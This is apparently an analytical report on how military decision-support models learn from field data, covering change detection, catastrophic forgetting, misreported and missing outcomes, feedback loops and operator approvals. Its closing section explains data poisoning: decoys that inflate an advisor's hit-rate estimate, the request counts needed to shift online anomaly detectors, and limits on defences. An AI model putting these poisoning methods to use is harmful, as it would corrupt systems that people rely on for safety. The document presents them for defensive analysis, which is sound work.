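The method works because the average score, as the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, is negative before the change and positive after it. Here it goes from −0.33 to +0.38 per engagement. The second figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence each new result supplies that the change has happened. Dividing the threshold of 5 by 0.38 gives a typical delay of about 13 engagements.

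*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a guarantee that false alarms come, on average, at least e^threshold observations apart. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 therefore increases the guaranteed minimum for this average from 148 engagements to nearly 1,100, while the delay rises only from 13 engagements to about 18.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in text from language models, gives the classical lower limit on the delay. If false alarms must be on average γ observations apart, and γ is large, no method can have a delay much shorter than ln γ divided by the divergence. CUSUM approaches this limit.

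Small changes take far longer to detect because each result supplies little evidence. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) illustrates CUSUM with a biased coin whose probability of one outcome goes from 1/5 to 1/4. Each toss supplies only about 0.0074 units of evidence, so the expected delay is about 800 tosses with a threshold of 6 and about 3,000 with a threshold of 22. A rise in the interceptors' miss rate from 20 to 25 per cent would be just as hard to detect, but the base would not need to detect it, because two interceptors are still enough at p = 0.75. A fall to p = 0.6 would matter, and with scores set for that change and a threshold of 5, the advisor would typically detect it in about 48 engagements.

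An alarm indicates that the hit rate has probably changed, but not what the new rate is. The advisor can still use it to decide when to give its prior less weight. Suppose the advisor keeps Beta(80, 20) in normal times and cuts it to Beta(8, 2) after an alarm. In the 20 engagements with 9 hits, the scores add up to 11 × 1.10 − 9 × 0.69 = 5.9, so the total must have reached 5 by the end, whatever order the hits and misses came in. The advisor would then have estimated the hit rate at 0.57 and recommended three interceptors. With Beta(80, 20) and no alarm, it stayed at two. A run of misses long enough to set off an alarm tends to exaggerate how far the rate has fallen, so the first estimate after an alarm will often be too low and the advisor should keep updating it.

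A plain CUSUM can also signal that interceptors have become worse when the shots have only become harder. If the enemy starts to attack mostly at night, more shots will miss even if the interceptors perform as well as before on each kind of shot. The same problem arises when surgeons take on sicker patients, so the hospital version adjusts each score for the patient's risk. A rise in the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of a miss by six, from 0.25 to 1.5. For a night shot with an expected miss rate of 0.5, the risk-adjusted formula with the same sixfold ratio scores a miss at +0.54 and a hit at −1.25. A miss on this harder shot therefore counts about half as much as a miss on an ordinary one, and a hit counts nearly twice as much.

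*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a second running total for detecting improvement, so the chart can track changes in both directions. For the air base, a p above 0.9 would mean one interceptor per drone was enough.

None of these formulas identifies what caused the misses. If the cause were the jammer that defeats both interceptors at once, lowering p would again be the wrong correction. An alarm is therefore also a good time for an analyst to examine the engagements themselves, as Williams did with the depth charges. The formulas also weight every report as if it were true, so a false report moves the estimate as far as a true one, whether it came from an observer's mistake or enemy deception.

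### Updating a neural network

Anyone can look up p and see that it changed from 0.8 to 0.57. The network that recognises the drones is harder to inspect because it may have millions of weights, few of which mean anything alone. Engineers train it by gradient descent. They measure the network's error on some examples, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times.

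Suppose a network with two weights, w and v, recommends w interceptors against a propeller drone and w + v against a jet drone, and that the right answers are 2 and 4. The developers trained it before the enemy had any jet drones, and delivered it with w = 2 and v = 0. The base now trains it on reports of jet drones only. Its answer for jets is 2, which is two too low, and raising w corrects this exactly as much as raising v. Training therefore raises both by the same amount, until w = 3 and v = 1. The answer for jets is now 4, but the answer for propeller drones has risen from 2 to 3, although none of the reports were about propeller drones.

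Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It comes from training on the new data alone, and there are three common ways to prevent it.

- Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. With propeller drones back in the data, training can't leave w at 3, and it settles at w = 2 and v = 2, which is right for both.
- Freezing holds some weights fixed. If w can't move, v has to do all the work and ends at 2.
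- A penalty makes it costly to move weights that mattered for the old task. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates the importance of each weight from the old data. Here it would find that w mattered and v did not, and training would again end at 2 and 2.

All three succeed completely here because it is obvious what each weight does. In a real network, this isn't obvious, the importance estimates can be wrong, and freezing too many weights leaves too few to learn the new task.

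*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, October 2026) benchmarks 18 such methods on a military problem, radar signal recognition. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work. A network learned 54 types of signal in ten successive groups. The score is F1, which combines the share of the network's labels that are correct with the share of each type's signals that it finds. "One pass" means that the network saw each new example once, as it might if signals arrived too fast to store.

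| Training method | F1, one pass (%) | F1, five passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 21.2 | 25.3 |
| Penalty (EWC) | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| Locking weights after each group (PackNet) | 51.4 | 58.9 |
| Replay, better of two simple versions | 59.1 | 67.3 |
| Stored examples used to block harmful updates (GEM) | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| All groups' data together | 68.1 | 73.0 |

Training on new data alone lost most of what the network could have learned. Extra passes made the forgetting worse, raising the average drop in score on earlier groups from 47 points to 61. PackNet forgot almost nothing but still scored lower than replay, because it reserves part of the network for each group of signals, which leaves less for later groups. The best results came from methods that kept old examples, with a store of only 5,120 samples out of about half a million. Rabie and colleagues also improved GEM, partly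 by penalising changes in the network's outputs on old examples from one version to the next. The improved method scored 66.2 per cent with one pass and 74.2 per cent with five, about level with training on all the data together.

These figures come from the easier form of the test, in which the network is told which of the ten groups a signal belongs to. A receiver on an aircraft would not have that information about an unknown radar. In the harder form, simple replay closed only 46 to 55 per cent of the gap between training on new data alone and training on everything, compared with 77 to 88 per cent in the easier one. All the signals were synthetic, although for one of the four datasets the researchers sent them over the air and recorded them with real hardware. For these reasons, the ranking of the methods is probably more useful to an air force than the scores.

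Large pretrained models seem to forget less if they also get some replay. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Two large models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, learned simulated handling tasks one after another. In one series, training only on each new task lowered their success on earlier tasks by an average of 70 and 75 percentage points. EWC hardly helped, with losses of 61 and 77 points, but replay reduced the loss to about zero.

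That result used a fifth of each old task's data. With only 2 per cent, the large models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. Some of the lost skill was still there in a sense, since a few steps of further training restored it.

EWC did much better on the radar signals than on the robots, while replay did well on both, so replay is the safer choice. But replay works only if someone has kept the old data. A contractor may own that data, or it may be too highly classified for the computer that does the update. An armed force that expects to retrain a recognition model should secure at least a representative sample of the model's training data when it buys the model. If it has all the data and a few days, it can retrain on the old and new data together, which came first or close to first in the radar benchmark.

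The air-base advisor can avoid much of this difficulty if its network only identifies the drone and a separate formula contains p. The base can then revise p after every raid without changing the network, which would need retraining only if drones started to look different to the sensors.

### Two designs for learning in the field

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), from the US Navy's aircraft research centre at Lakehurst, New Jersey, proposes a system of safeguards around a network that keeps learning. The eventual aim is to track activity on aircraft carrier decks automatically. Several small image classifiers each give an answer, and a "manager" network weights each answer by its estimate of that classifier's reliability. Another network, the shift detector, is trained to reproduce the images in the original data. If it reproduces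 a new image badly, the image is probably unlike anything in training.

Each classifier has two sets of weights, one in use and one that keeps learning. The learning set replaces the set in use only if it meets the performance standards and the set in use either fails them or does worse. A supervisor must also approve the replacement unless a setting turns this requirement off.

The tests used pictures of handwritten digits, rotated by various angles. A classifier trained on digits turned by 0 to 10 degrees scored 100 per cent on digits turned by 10 to 20 degrees and 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees, where guessing would score about 10. As intended, the shift detector's error grew as the digits turned further from the training range. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range when the digits turned slowly, but made no significant difference when they turned quickly.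 The paper gives the fast rate as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20 degrees, so it is hard to say how slow a change has to be for retraining to help.

Goodman and colleagues conclude that their framework extended the classifier's "safe working envelope", and their tests support this for rotated digits that change slowly. They did not test it on pictures of a flight deck, and they left two further components for later experiments, one that predicts future performance and one that certifies the system. They also point out that a fielded system cannot measure its own accuracy on live data, because nobody has labelled the data. Their monitor uses the classifiers' confidence instead, and the system retrains partly on labels it assigned confidently. Confidence and accuracy did go together in the tests, but a network that was confident in wrong labels would retrain on its own mistakes.

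*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* describes a field-adaptive design that adds new experience to a separate memory instead of retraining. It stores this experience in "capsules", each of which holds a movement and the situation it suits. When a robot meets a situation near the edge of what a capsule covers, and its confidence drops, it adapts the stored movement to the new scene and tries it. If its sensors confirm that the attempt succeeded, it saves the adapted movement as a new capsule. Each capsule also has a persistence score, which shrinks at every cycle according to the capsule's own forgetting factor. Using the capsule restores the score, and the system deletes capsules whose score falls too low.

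The paper's main result is a gain of 13.9 percentage points from learning after deployment, from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent, averaged over families of individual skills. Success on whole tasks, on the same five kinds of robot, rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points, to an average of 68 per cent. The measures differ, but a buyer would care more about whole tasks. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether gains of around 2 points exceed chance. Six of the ten authors work for Skylark Labs, whose own dataset the robots trained on.

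The evidence on forgetting is better, but it comes only from simulation, not from the physical robots. The researchers put a simulated robot through five environments in a row and, after each new one, retested it on the earlier ones. The memory design lost 0.5 points on average across the retests and 0.6 points in the last. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights, lost 11.4 points on average and 18.2 in the last. The researchers say the design lets the robot write a capsule on its own computer within the time the controls allow, but they leave measuring this in the field to future work. They also don't report how often capsules are saved in error, and they acknowledge that the robot could keep using a wrong one.

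For an advisor, the greater limitation is that the system saves only successes. The paper does not cover correcting stored skills after failures in the field, or handling anything that resembles no existing skill. The air-base advisor could detect the fall in p only because its data included the 11 misses. With only the 9 hits stored, it would have had no basis for recommending a third interceptor.

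## How can updating mislead the model without any enemy action?

The updating formulas treat every report as true, but wartime reports are often wrong or unrepresentative, even when nobody is trying to deceive the advisor. Once staff act on the advice, that advice also affects which reports come in.

### Wrong outcome reports

Suppose the true hit probability at the air base has fallen to 0.4. When an interceptor hits a drone, the crew reports a hit 95 per cent of the time. When it misses, the crew still reports a hit 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the drone flew below radar cover and vanished from the screen. Of every 100 shots, 40 hit and produce 38 reported hits, and 60 miss and produce another 18. The recorded hit rate is therefore 0.56, and the advisor recommends three interceptors per drone to meet the commander's standard of 90 per cent. Three would actually destroy a drone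 only 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³), so the base needs five to meet the standard.

More reports would not help, because these errors don't cancel out. After 10,000 shots the advisor would be almost certain of the wrong number.

The base could correct the number if it knew how often crews make each mistake. Let r be the recorded hit rate, s the share of real hits that crews report as hits, and f the share of misses that they report as hits. Then r = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives

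p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Here that is (0.56 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.4, the true value. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the same correction for medical tests. In its example, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa (5.3 per cent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Allowing for the test's errors cut the estimate to 2.4 per cent. But the false-positive rate came from a check on just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

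The air base would have a similar problem. If its analysts thought f was 0.2, they would calculate p as 0.48 and the advisor would recommend four interceptors. If they thought f was 0.4, they would calculate p as 0.29 and the advisor would recommend seven. The best remedy is an independent check, in which a separate team finds out what happened to a random sample of drones. The team would have to investigate about 83 shots to find 50 misses, and even then its margin of error on f would be about 13 percentage points, too wide to rule out 0.2 or 0.4.

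An army can send someone to inspect the drones that fall near its base, but it usually can't inspect targets it attacks behind enemy lines. It could measure its crews' reporting errors on a test range, but Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must also hold in the setting where analysts apply them. Crews under fire, at night or above cloud will probably make more mistakes than they would on a range.

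### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, partly to stop its forces from attacking Albanians in the province of Kosovo. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, compares several counts of the army vehicles that NATO aircraft hit there.

| Evidence | Tanks and self-propelled guns | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff, June 1999 | 120 | Not specified in the briefing |
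| NATO reassessment, September 1999 | 93 | Hit, according to at least two sources |
| Wrecks that inspectors found | 26 | Destroyed |
| Yugoslav arms-control declarations, 1999 and 2000 | 10 | Fall in the whole country's holdings |

The largest number is 12 times the smallest, partly because the numbers measure different things. NATO counted a strike as successful if at least two sources, such as a pilot's report and cockpit video, confirmed that an aircraft had released its weapon on what looked like a valid target. This is much easier than destroying a tank. An advisor that learned the chance of destroying a tank from NATO's successful strikes would overestimate it, even if every entry were correct.

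*Newsweek* added to the confusion in May 2000 by reporting that the real number was 14, and *Disjointed War* lists that figure alongside the 120 and the 93. But the 14 seems to cover only tanks. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) lists the wrecks as 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, so it is fairer to compare the 120 and the 93 with the total of 26.

NATO's reviewers had started with 181 reported strikes on such vehicles. According to The Independent, they found the 26 wrecks, confirmed another 67 hits from several sources, and attributed 19 reports to double counting and 9 to decoys. They could not confirm the other 60. A model that counted each of the 181 reports as a destroyed vehicle would have recorded about seven destroyed vehicles for every wreck found.

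The dispute is mostly about the 67 vehicles that left no wreck. Brigadier General John Corley, who led the review, said that Yugoslav troops had quickly removed damaged equipment, as armies normally do. *Disjointed War* doubts that they removed much, because they had few heavy transporters and were constantly exposed to air attack. Inspectors also found no drag marks, and the units that left Kosovo after the war appeared to have plenty of undamaged equipment. *Disjointed War* suggests that some weapons missed and that crews repaired some of the damage on the spot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* points out that *Newsweek* had obtained a working draft from one part of a team whose job was to study weapon effects on equipment it could still examine. Such a team would miss anything the Yugoslavs had taken away.

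The arms-control declarations can't establish how many vehicles were destroyed either. They show a fall of nine tanks, but inspectors found 14 wrecked ones, so the declarations can't be a simple record of losses. The evidence suggests that the number of destroyed vehicles was much closer to 26 than to 120, but it doesn't give an exact figure.

Even this review, which sent inspectors to 429 places, could not have supplied s and f. CBS News (1999) reported that pilots claimed hits on 1,955 of about 3,000 missions. The reviewers examined those claims, which can show what share of the claimed hits were real. To calculate f, they would also have needed the number of misses that pilots correctly reported, and to calculate s, the number of hits that pilots reported as misses.

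An advisor that updated every night would also have learned from early damage claims when it most needed the inspectors' later findings. In the last days of the war, US military leaders claimed that NATO had destroyed half of the 300 Yugoslav tanks in Kosovo, according to NDU Press (2019). The inspectors began work in July, after the bombing had ended. The advisor could limit the harm by keeping "unconfirmed" as a separate category and revising its estimate as checked results came in, though it would then adjust more slowly to real changes.

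### Outcomes that nobody records

Accurate reports can also mislead an advisor if some outcomes never produce a report. Suppose small teams with portable launchers guard the outskirts of the air base. The true hit probability is 0.4, and after half of all misses the drone destroys the team before the team can report. Of 100 shots, 40 hit and 60 miss, but headquarters receives reports of only 30 misses. The recorded hit rate is 40/70, or 0.57, which is almost the same error as before.

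The remedy is to count the shots separately from the reports. If the base's radar detected 100 launches and headquarters received 70 reports, 40 of them hits, then 30 results are missing. The true hit rate must lie between 0.4, if all the missing shots missed, and 0.7, if they all hit. This range is uncomfortably wide, and someone has to keep the count during an attack.

A decision can also prevent an outcome from being observed. A bank must make a loan to learn whether the borrower would repay it, and the base must fire an interceptor to learn whether it would hit a particular drone. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines it as having recorded outcomes only for cases where the decision was yes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising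 the problem for machine learning in 2017. It also links the problem to verification bias in medicine, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients.

Suppose 100 drones approach, and the officers fire one interceptor at each of 60 and hit 48. The recorded hit rate is 0.8. The rate for all 100 could be as low as 0.48, if every shot at the other 40 would have missed, or as high as 0.88, if every one would have hit. If the officers chose the slow, easy drones, it is probably below 0.8. The advisor would recommend four interceptors for each drone at a rate of 0.48 and two at 0.88.

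The model could better estimate an interceptor's hit rate by estimating it for each type of drone and weighting the types by how often they appear. But officers may hold fire for reasons that aren't in the data, such as an odd flight path. When decision-makers use unrecorded information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random among cases that look alike in the data, and that some outcomes are recorded for every kind of case. If officers never fire at jet drones, the second assumption fails, and no weighting can show how an interceptor would do against one. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the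 data include everything relevant that the decision-makers knew.

Testing a new version on the same records doesn't solve this. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the test data come from the decision process developers are trying to improve. A version that recommends firing at different drones would be scored mostly on the drones the old process chose.

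The surest remedy is a random audit, in which the base fires at a few of the drones it would normally leave alone. Firing at one in ten of them would use four interceptors for every 100 drones overall and give 40 results after 1,000 drones. A base short of interceptors might reasonably refuse. Holding fire at random could let through a drone that kills people, so an audit should only add shots.

Differences between officers can provide evidence without using extra interceptors. If officers rotate without regard to the kind of raid, the shifts of one who fires readily will include outcomes that are missing from a more cautious colleague's shifts. This can't help with drones that every officer ignores.

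### Feedback loops

When a decision-support model's recommendations determine where forces look, they also determine what data are collected for updating it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), which examines software that sends police to places where they have recorded crime before. The paper's model applies equally well to a surveillance drone that can watch one of two sectors each day.

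Imagine an urn with a red ball for each past detection in sector A and a black ball for each one in sector B. Every morning the staff draw a ball at random, send the drone to that sector and put the ball back. If the drone detects something, they add another ball of the same colour. A sector with more records gets more visits, which produce more records.

If the two sectors are equally active, the urn's long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start, so it need not settle at half. With one of each, every split is equally likely, and there is a 40 per cent chance that one sector ends up with more than four-fifths of the visits. With eight red and two black, the long-run share of red averages 80 per cent. The staff could therefore collect data for years without learning that the sectors were equally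 active.

Ensign and colleagues prove that even a small real difference, such as a 10 per cent chance of a detection on each visit to A and 11 per cent on each visit to B, eventually sends all the visits to B. But this could take a very long time. B's records typically grow about 12.6-fold while A's grow tenfold. If each started with 100, A would have 1,000 and B about 1,260 after nearly 20,000 visits, and B would still be getting only 56 per cent of visits. In a war lasting months or a few years, the starting records would matter much more than such a small difference in activity.

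Those records can be badly out of proportion to actual incidents. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, where one neighbourhood had 609 past incidents on record and another had 7. Estimates of actual drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. Policing in proportion to these estimates would send 61 per cent of patrols to the first neighbourhood, but the simulated system ended up sending all of them there. This happened even though each record had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in every round, which makes old data fade, as a forgetting factor does. Such fading may even add to the problem, because a sector that nobody visits will in time lose its last record, and the urn model will never assign a patrol there again.

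Reports that don't depend on the drone's route help considerably. Police get them from residents' calls, and an army might get them from troops on the ground or intercepted radio messages. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that such reports reduce the error without removing it, but by their formula the remaining error can be small. For Oakland's two busiest neighbourhoods, with both kinds of report weighted equally, the formula gives the busier one about 60 per cent of patrols, when its proportionate share would be 57. If two sectors are equally active, it splits patrols evenly. The formula assumes that the independent reports are proportional to real activity, which would be optimistic for a sector with few troops.

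Another remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from places the drone visits often. Suppose it spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and detects something on 10 per cent of days in each. A then has 90 records and B has 10. If the staff keep each record from A with probability 0.1 and each record from B with probability 0.9, they will keep about nine from each, correctly indicating equal activity. This discards about 82 of the 100 records. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, this change brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

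Neither version of the record can correct for a sector that the drone never visits. The armed force therefore needs some flights chosen independently of the model's advice, such as one in ten sent to a random sector. With 20 flights a day, two would be random, possibly while a brigade under attack was asking for all 20. At a 10 per cent detection rate, those two daily flights would produce only about six detections a month, but they could find enemy activity where the model predicts none.

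#### When the advice changes the outcome

Advice can change the outcome itself, whereas the drone's route affects only what gets recorded. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an advisor forecasts the risk of ambush on a supply route and staff assign escorts in proportion to the forecast. Without escorts, 40 per cent of convoys would be ambushed. For every 10 percentage points of forecast risk, staff assign enough escorts to cut the real risk by 5 points.

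The first version of the model forecasts that the enemy will ambush 40 per cent of convoys, so the staff send many escorts and the enemy ambushes 20 per cent. Engineers retrain the model on these results, and it forecasts 20 per cent. The staff send fewer escorts, and ambushes rise to 30 per cent. The next version forecasts 30 per cent, and the real figure is 25 per cent. The forecasts of later versions settle near 27 per cent.

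At that point the forecast is correct and further retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. They prove that retraining reaches it if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and its error measure has a suitable mathematical form, but that a stable model need not be the best one. Stability also has a practical danger, because an officer who took 27 per cent to be the risk of the road itself might withdraw the escorts and expose the convoys to a risk of 40 per cent. If staff reacted so strongly that a 10-point rise in the forecast cut the risk by more than 10 points, the forecasts would swing more widely with each retraining instead of settling.

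Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He proves that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong, as long as a large enough penalty restrains its predictions. If the influence is the same everywhere, the penalty scales every forecast by the same factor, so the advisor would still rank routes correctly but could be far off on the actual risks.

Hardt also shows how to recover the underlying risk from three successive versions. The convoy forecasts were 40, 20 and 30. The second change (+10) is −0.5 times the first (−20), and this ratio measures the effect of the advice. The risk without escorts is therefore 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 per cent. The calculation can fail if the risk or the response to the forecasts changes between versions. In war the enemy may move its ambushes, and staff who have seen bad forecasts may stop following them. *Performative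 Prediction* (2023), a later survey, mentions research on this loss of trust. Hardt's proofs also require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, and this requirement is not met when a drone abandons a sector.

A more direct remedy is to record the escorts along with the outcome and estimate the risk at each level of protection. This works only if escort strength varies for reasons other than the forecast, such as vehicle breakdowns. Weakening some escorts on purpose would give better data but would risk soldiers' lives.

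A feedback loop is harder to notice when it passes through another model. Diethe and colleagues warn of hidden feedback loops when one model's outputs become another's inputs. A route advisor's forecasts might feed a fuel planner, whose deliveries determine which routes convoys use next month. Each development team could examine its own model and find nothing wrong.

### Learning from operators' approvals

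Outcomes arrive late and are hard to check, so developers may prefer to train the advisor on whether officers approve its recommendations. Officers answer almost every recommendation, usually within minutes, and they may know things that aren't in the data. But an officer's approval doesn't show that the advice was good.

Suppose an advisor makes 100 recommendations and is right 70 per cent of the time, in busy and quiet periods alike. In quiet periods, officers check carefully and always judge correctly. In busy ones they approve everything, through haste or automation bias. If 60 of the recommendations come in busy periods, officers approve all of those and 28 of the other 40, for an approval rate of 88 per cent. If 80 come in busy periods, the rate rises to 94 per cent, although the advisor is no better. Anyone measuring quality by approvals would conclude that it had improved.

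The correction for wrong outcome reports applies here too, with f as the share of bad recommendations that officers approve. In the first case f is 0.6, and (0.88 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) gives the true figure of 70 per cent. But f rises with the workload, and it may rise further as officers see a high approval rate and conclude that checking is unnecessary.

If officers often reject advice to withdraw, a model could learn to stop giving it, even when withdrawal would save the unit, just as dismissed warnings could raise the air base's warning threshold. The order of the options can also mislead the model. Hardt observes that people click on what an online recommender ranks highly, and a hurried officer will probably likewise favor the top of a list of courses of action. Updating on those choices would then reinforce the model's first choice partly because the model had ranked it first.

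Officers' judgement still contains useful information, particularly where outcomes are missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) proposes filling some of those gaps with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. Its real-world example is the screening of calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Combining decisions with outcomes did best in all the simulations except in what the paper calls its failure mode. However, agreement among experts is much weaker evidence if they all saw the model's recommendation before deciding. If ten officers accept the same recommendation without checking it, their agreement adds no independent evidence that it was right.

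The best remedy is to collect some judgements that the advice can't have influenced. For a random one in twenty recommendations, the officer could record a decision before seeing the advisor's, and a second officer could later review the case against whatever outcome is known. This takes up two people's time, and in an air raid even a minute's delay may be too much. Restricting the checks to quiet periods would be safer but would miss the rushed approvals that cause most of the trouble. The software can at least record how long those approvals took, along with every other decision. An approval after two seconds is poor evidence that anyone checked the recommendation, so developers can leave it out of the training data.

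## How can an enemy steer what the model learns?

An enemy who knows that an advisor learns from field reports can try to control what it learns. This is called data poisoning, and its effects last longer than those of ordinary deception. If the enemy makes 12 drones look like 20 on the air base's radar, the base wastes interceptors that night, but the advisor's estimates are sound again in the morning. If false data make the advisor estimate that interceptors hit twice as often as they do, its advice is wrong for every raid until new evidence corrects the estimate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists both threats and includes the example of a military decision aid that receives deceptive data from an adversary. With online updating, the two threats overlap because the data used for tonight's advice also train the model for tomorrow.

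An enemy can poison stored data by altering records or inserting false ones. This requires access to the system through a network, a supplier or an agent, and it may leave traces, such as a mismatch between the database and the radar's own log. The enemy can also stage real events for the sensors to observe, which requires no access to the system and produces only accurate reports.

Armies have long used decoys to draw fire. Some of NATO's reported strikes in Kosovo hit decoys. The Yugoslavs were presumably only trying to protect their tanks, but a model trained on those reports would have learned partly from strikes on decoys.

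### Teaching the advisor with decoys

Suppose interceptors hit the enemy's drones with probability 0.4. The advisor has learned this rate and recommends five interceptors per drone. The enemy now sends cheap, slow decoys that look like the real drones on radar. Every interceptor fired at a decoy hits, and the base truthfully reports each hit.

After k hits in a row, the advisor's estimate is 1 − 0.6 × λ^k, which reaches 0.8 once λ^k has fallen to a third. This takes 22 hits with a forgetting factor of 0.95 and 110 with a factor of 0.99. The advisor then recommends two interceptors per drone and predicts that they will stop it 96 per cent of the time, but they stop a real drone only 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If 12 real drones arrive together, about 4.3 get through on average, compared with 0.9 if the base had fired five interceptors at each. The enemy could stop earlier, because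 the advisor recommends two interceptors as soon as its estimate passes about 0.68, which takes 13 hits with a factor of 0.95 and 64 with a factor of 0.99.

The setting that adapts quickly to a new drone also lets the enemy mislead the advisor with a fifth as many decoys. But once misled, an advisor on the slower setting takes about five times as long to recover, so an enemy that uses five times as many decoys also benefits for about five times as long.

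A change detector could help or make matters worse, depending on how the software responds to an alarm. If the base runs a CUSUM set to detect a rise in hit probability from 0.4 to 0.8, each hit adds 0.69, and the total passes a threshold of 5 at the eighth decoy. That is early enough for an analyst to ask why the interceptors have suddenly improved. But if the software responds to every alarm by giving old evidence less weight, the remaining decoys will move the estimate even faster.

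Real drones that arrive among the decoys pull the estimate back down. If decoys make up a share s of all engagements, the estimate settles around 0.4 + 0.6s, regardless of the forgetting factor. To hold it above 0.68, the enemy would have to keep decoys at about 47 per cent of engagements, which would cost more than sending decoys for a week and following them with one large raid.

### How much influence an enemy can gain

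Computer security researchers studied this problem well before military decision-support models learned from data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) examines software that protects a web server by averaging past requests and flagging any new one that lies more than a fixed distance from the average. An attacker can send requests just inside this limit, each of which moves the average slightly towards the attack they eventually want to make.

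The number of requests an attacker needs depends on how much past data the software keeps. In the formulas below, D is the shift in multiples of the fixed distance, and n is the number of past requests in the average. If the software averages everything it has ever seen, the attacker needs at least n × (e^D − 1) requests. If it keeps a window of fixed size, n × D requests are enough under the simplest rules for discarding old data. With n = 100, a shift of three takes at least 1,909 requests in the first case, while 300 are enough in the second. A shift of five takes at least 14,741 in the first case, while 500 are enough in the second. In tests on real web traffic with a window of 250 requests, the attacks succeeded after a number of replacements equal to at most 35 per cent of the window size.

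An air base that averaged all its past engagements would also be harder to mislead. After 1,000 engagements at a hit rate of 0.4, it would take 2,000 hits on decoys to raise the average to 0.8. But the average would also adjust very slowly to a real new drone. Kloft and Laskov make the same point about their own software, whose purpose is to adapt.

The figures above assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the fixed distance, however long the attack goes on. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move the average by about a twentieth of that distance. This is a much better guarantee than a long memory gives, and it suggests that a base should watch what share of its evidence the enemy could have staged. But the proof assumes that the average of the honest data stays constant,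 which is not the case in a war.

The defender can't count on the attacker's ignorance. Kloft and Laskov follow a principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works, so keeping the forgetting factor secret is poor protection. The attacker also doesn't have to predict the data that honest users will send. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) computed near-optimal attacks on a data stream without that knowledge. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) found that a properly calibrated attacker who makes the best move at each step can do as well as one who knows the whole stream in advance.

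*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines whether any defence can work when a model learns from one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving its weights too far from their previous values. EWC, the penalty method from the radar benchmark, belongs to the same broad family. Hu and Duan can guarantee that the model still converges on the right answer if the enemy poisons only a fixed number of batches, however badly, or poisons many batches with limited noise that leaves the average unchanged.

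They prove that no method in this family can guarantee convergence in every case if the enemy poisons a constant share of the batches and shifts their average, even by a limited amount. Such poisoned data are statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the world. Placing decoys in every month's reports would be an attack of this kind. The theorem doesn't show that every such attack succeeds, and it doesn't cover methods that replay old examples.

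One defence against rare poisoning compares the model's two latest updates. A large jump may come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that is repairing earlier damage, and the comparison helps to distinguish the two. The model then rejects the suspicious batch. This assumes that the right answers for successive batches are fairly close together. A new enemy weapon could break that assumption, and the defence might then reject the first accurate reports of it.

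### Acting out a false enemy

Besides facts about equipment, such as hit probabilities, an advisor may learn what the enemy wants, which the enemy can misrepresent by its behaviour. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses this with security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker watches before choosing one. Airport police in Los Angeles and the US Coast Guard have used scheduling systems based on such games.

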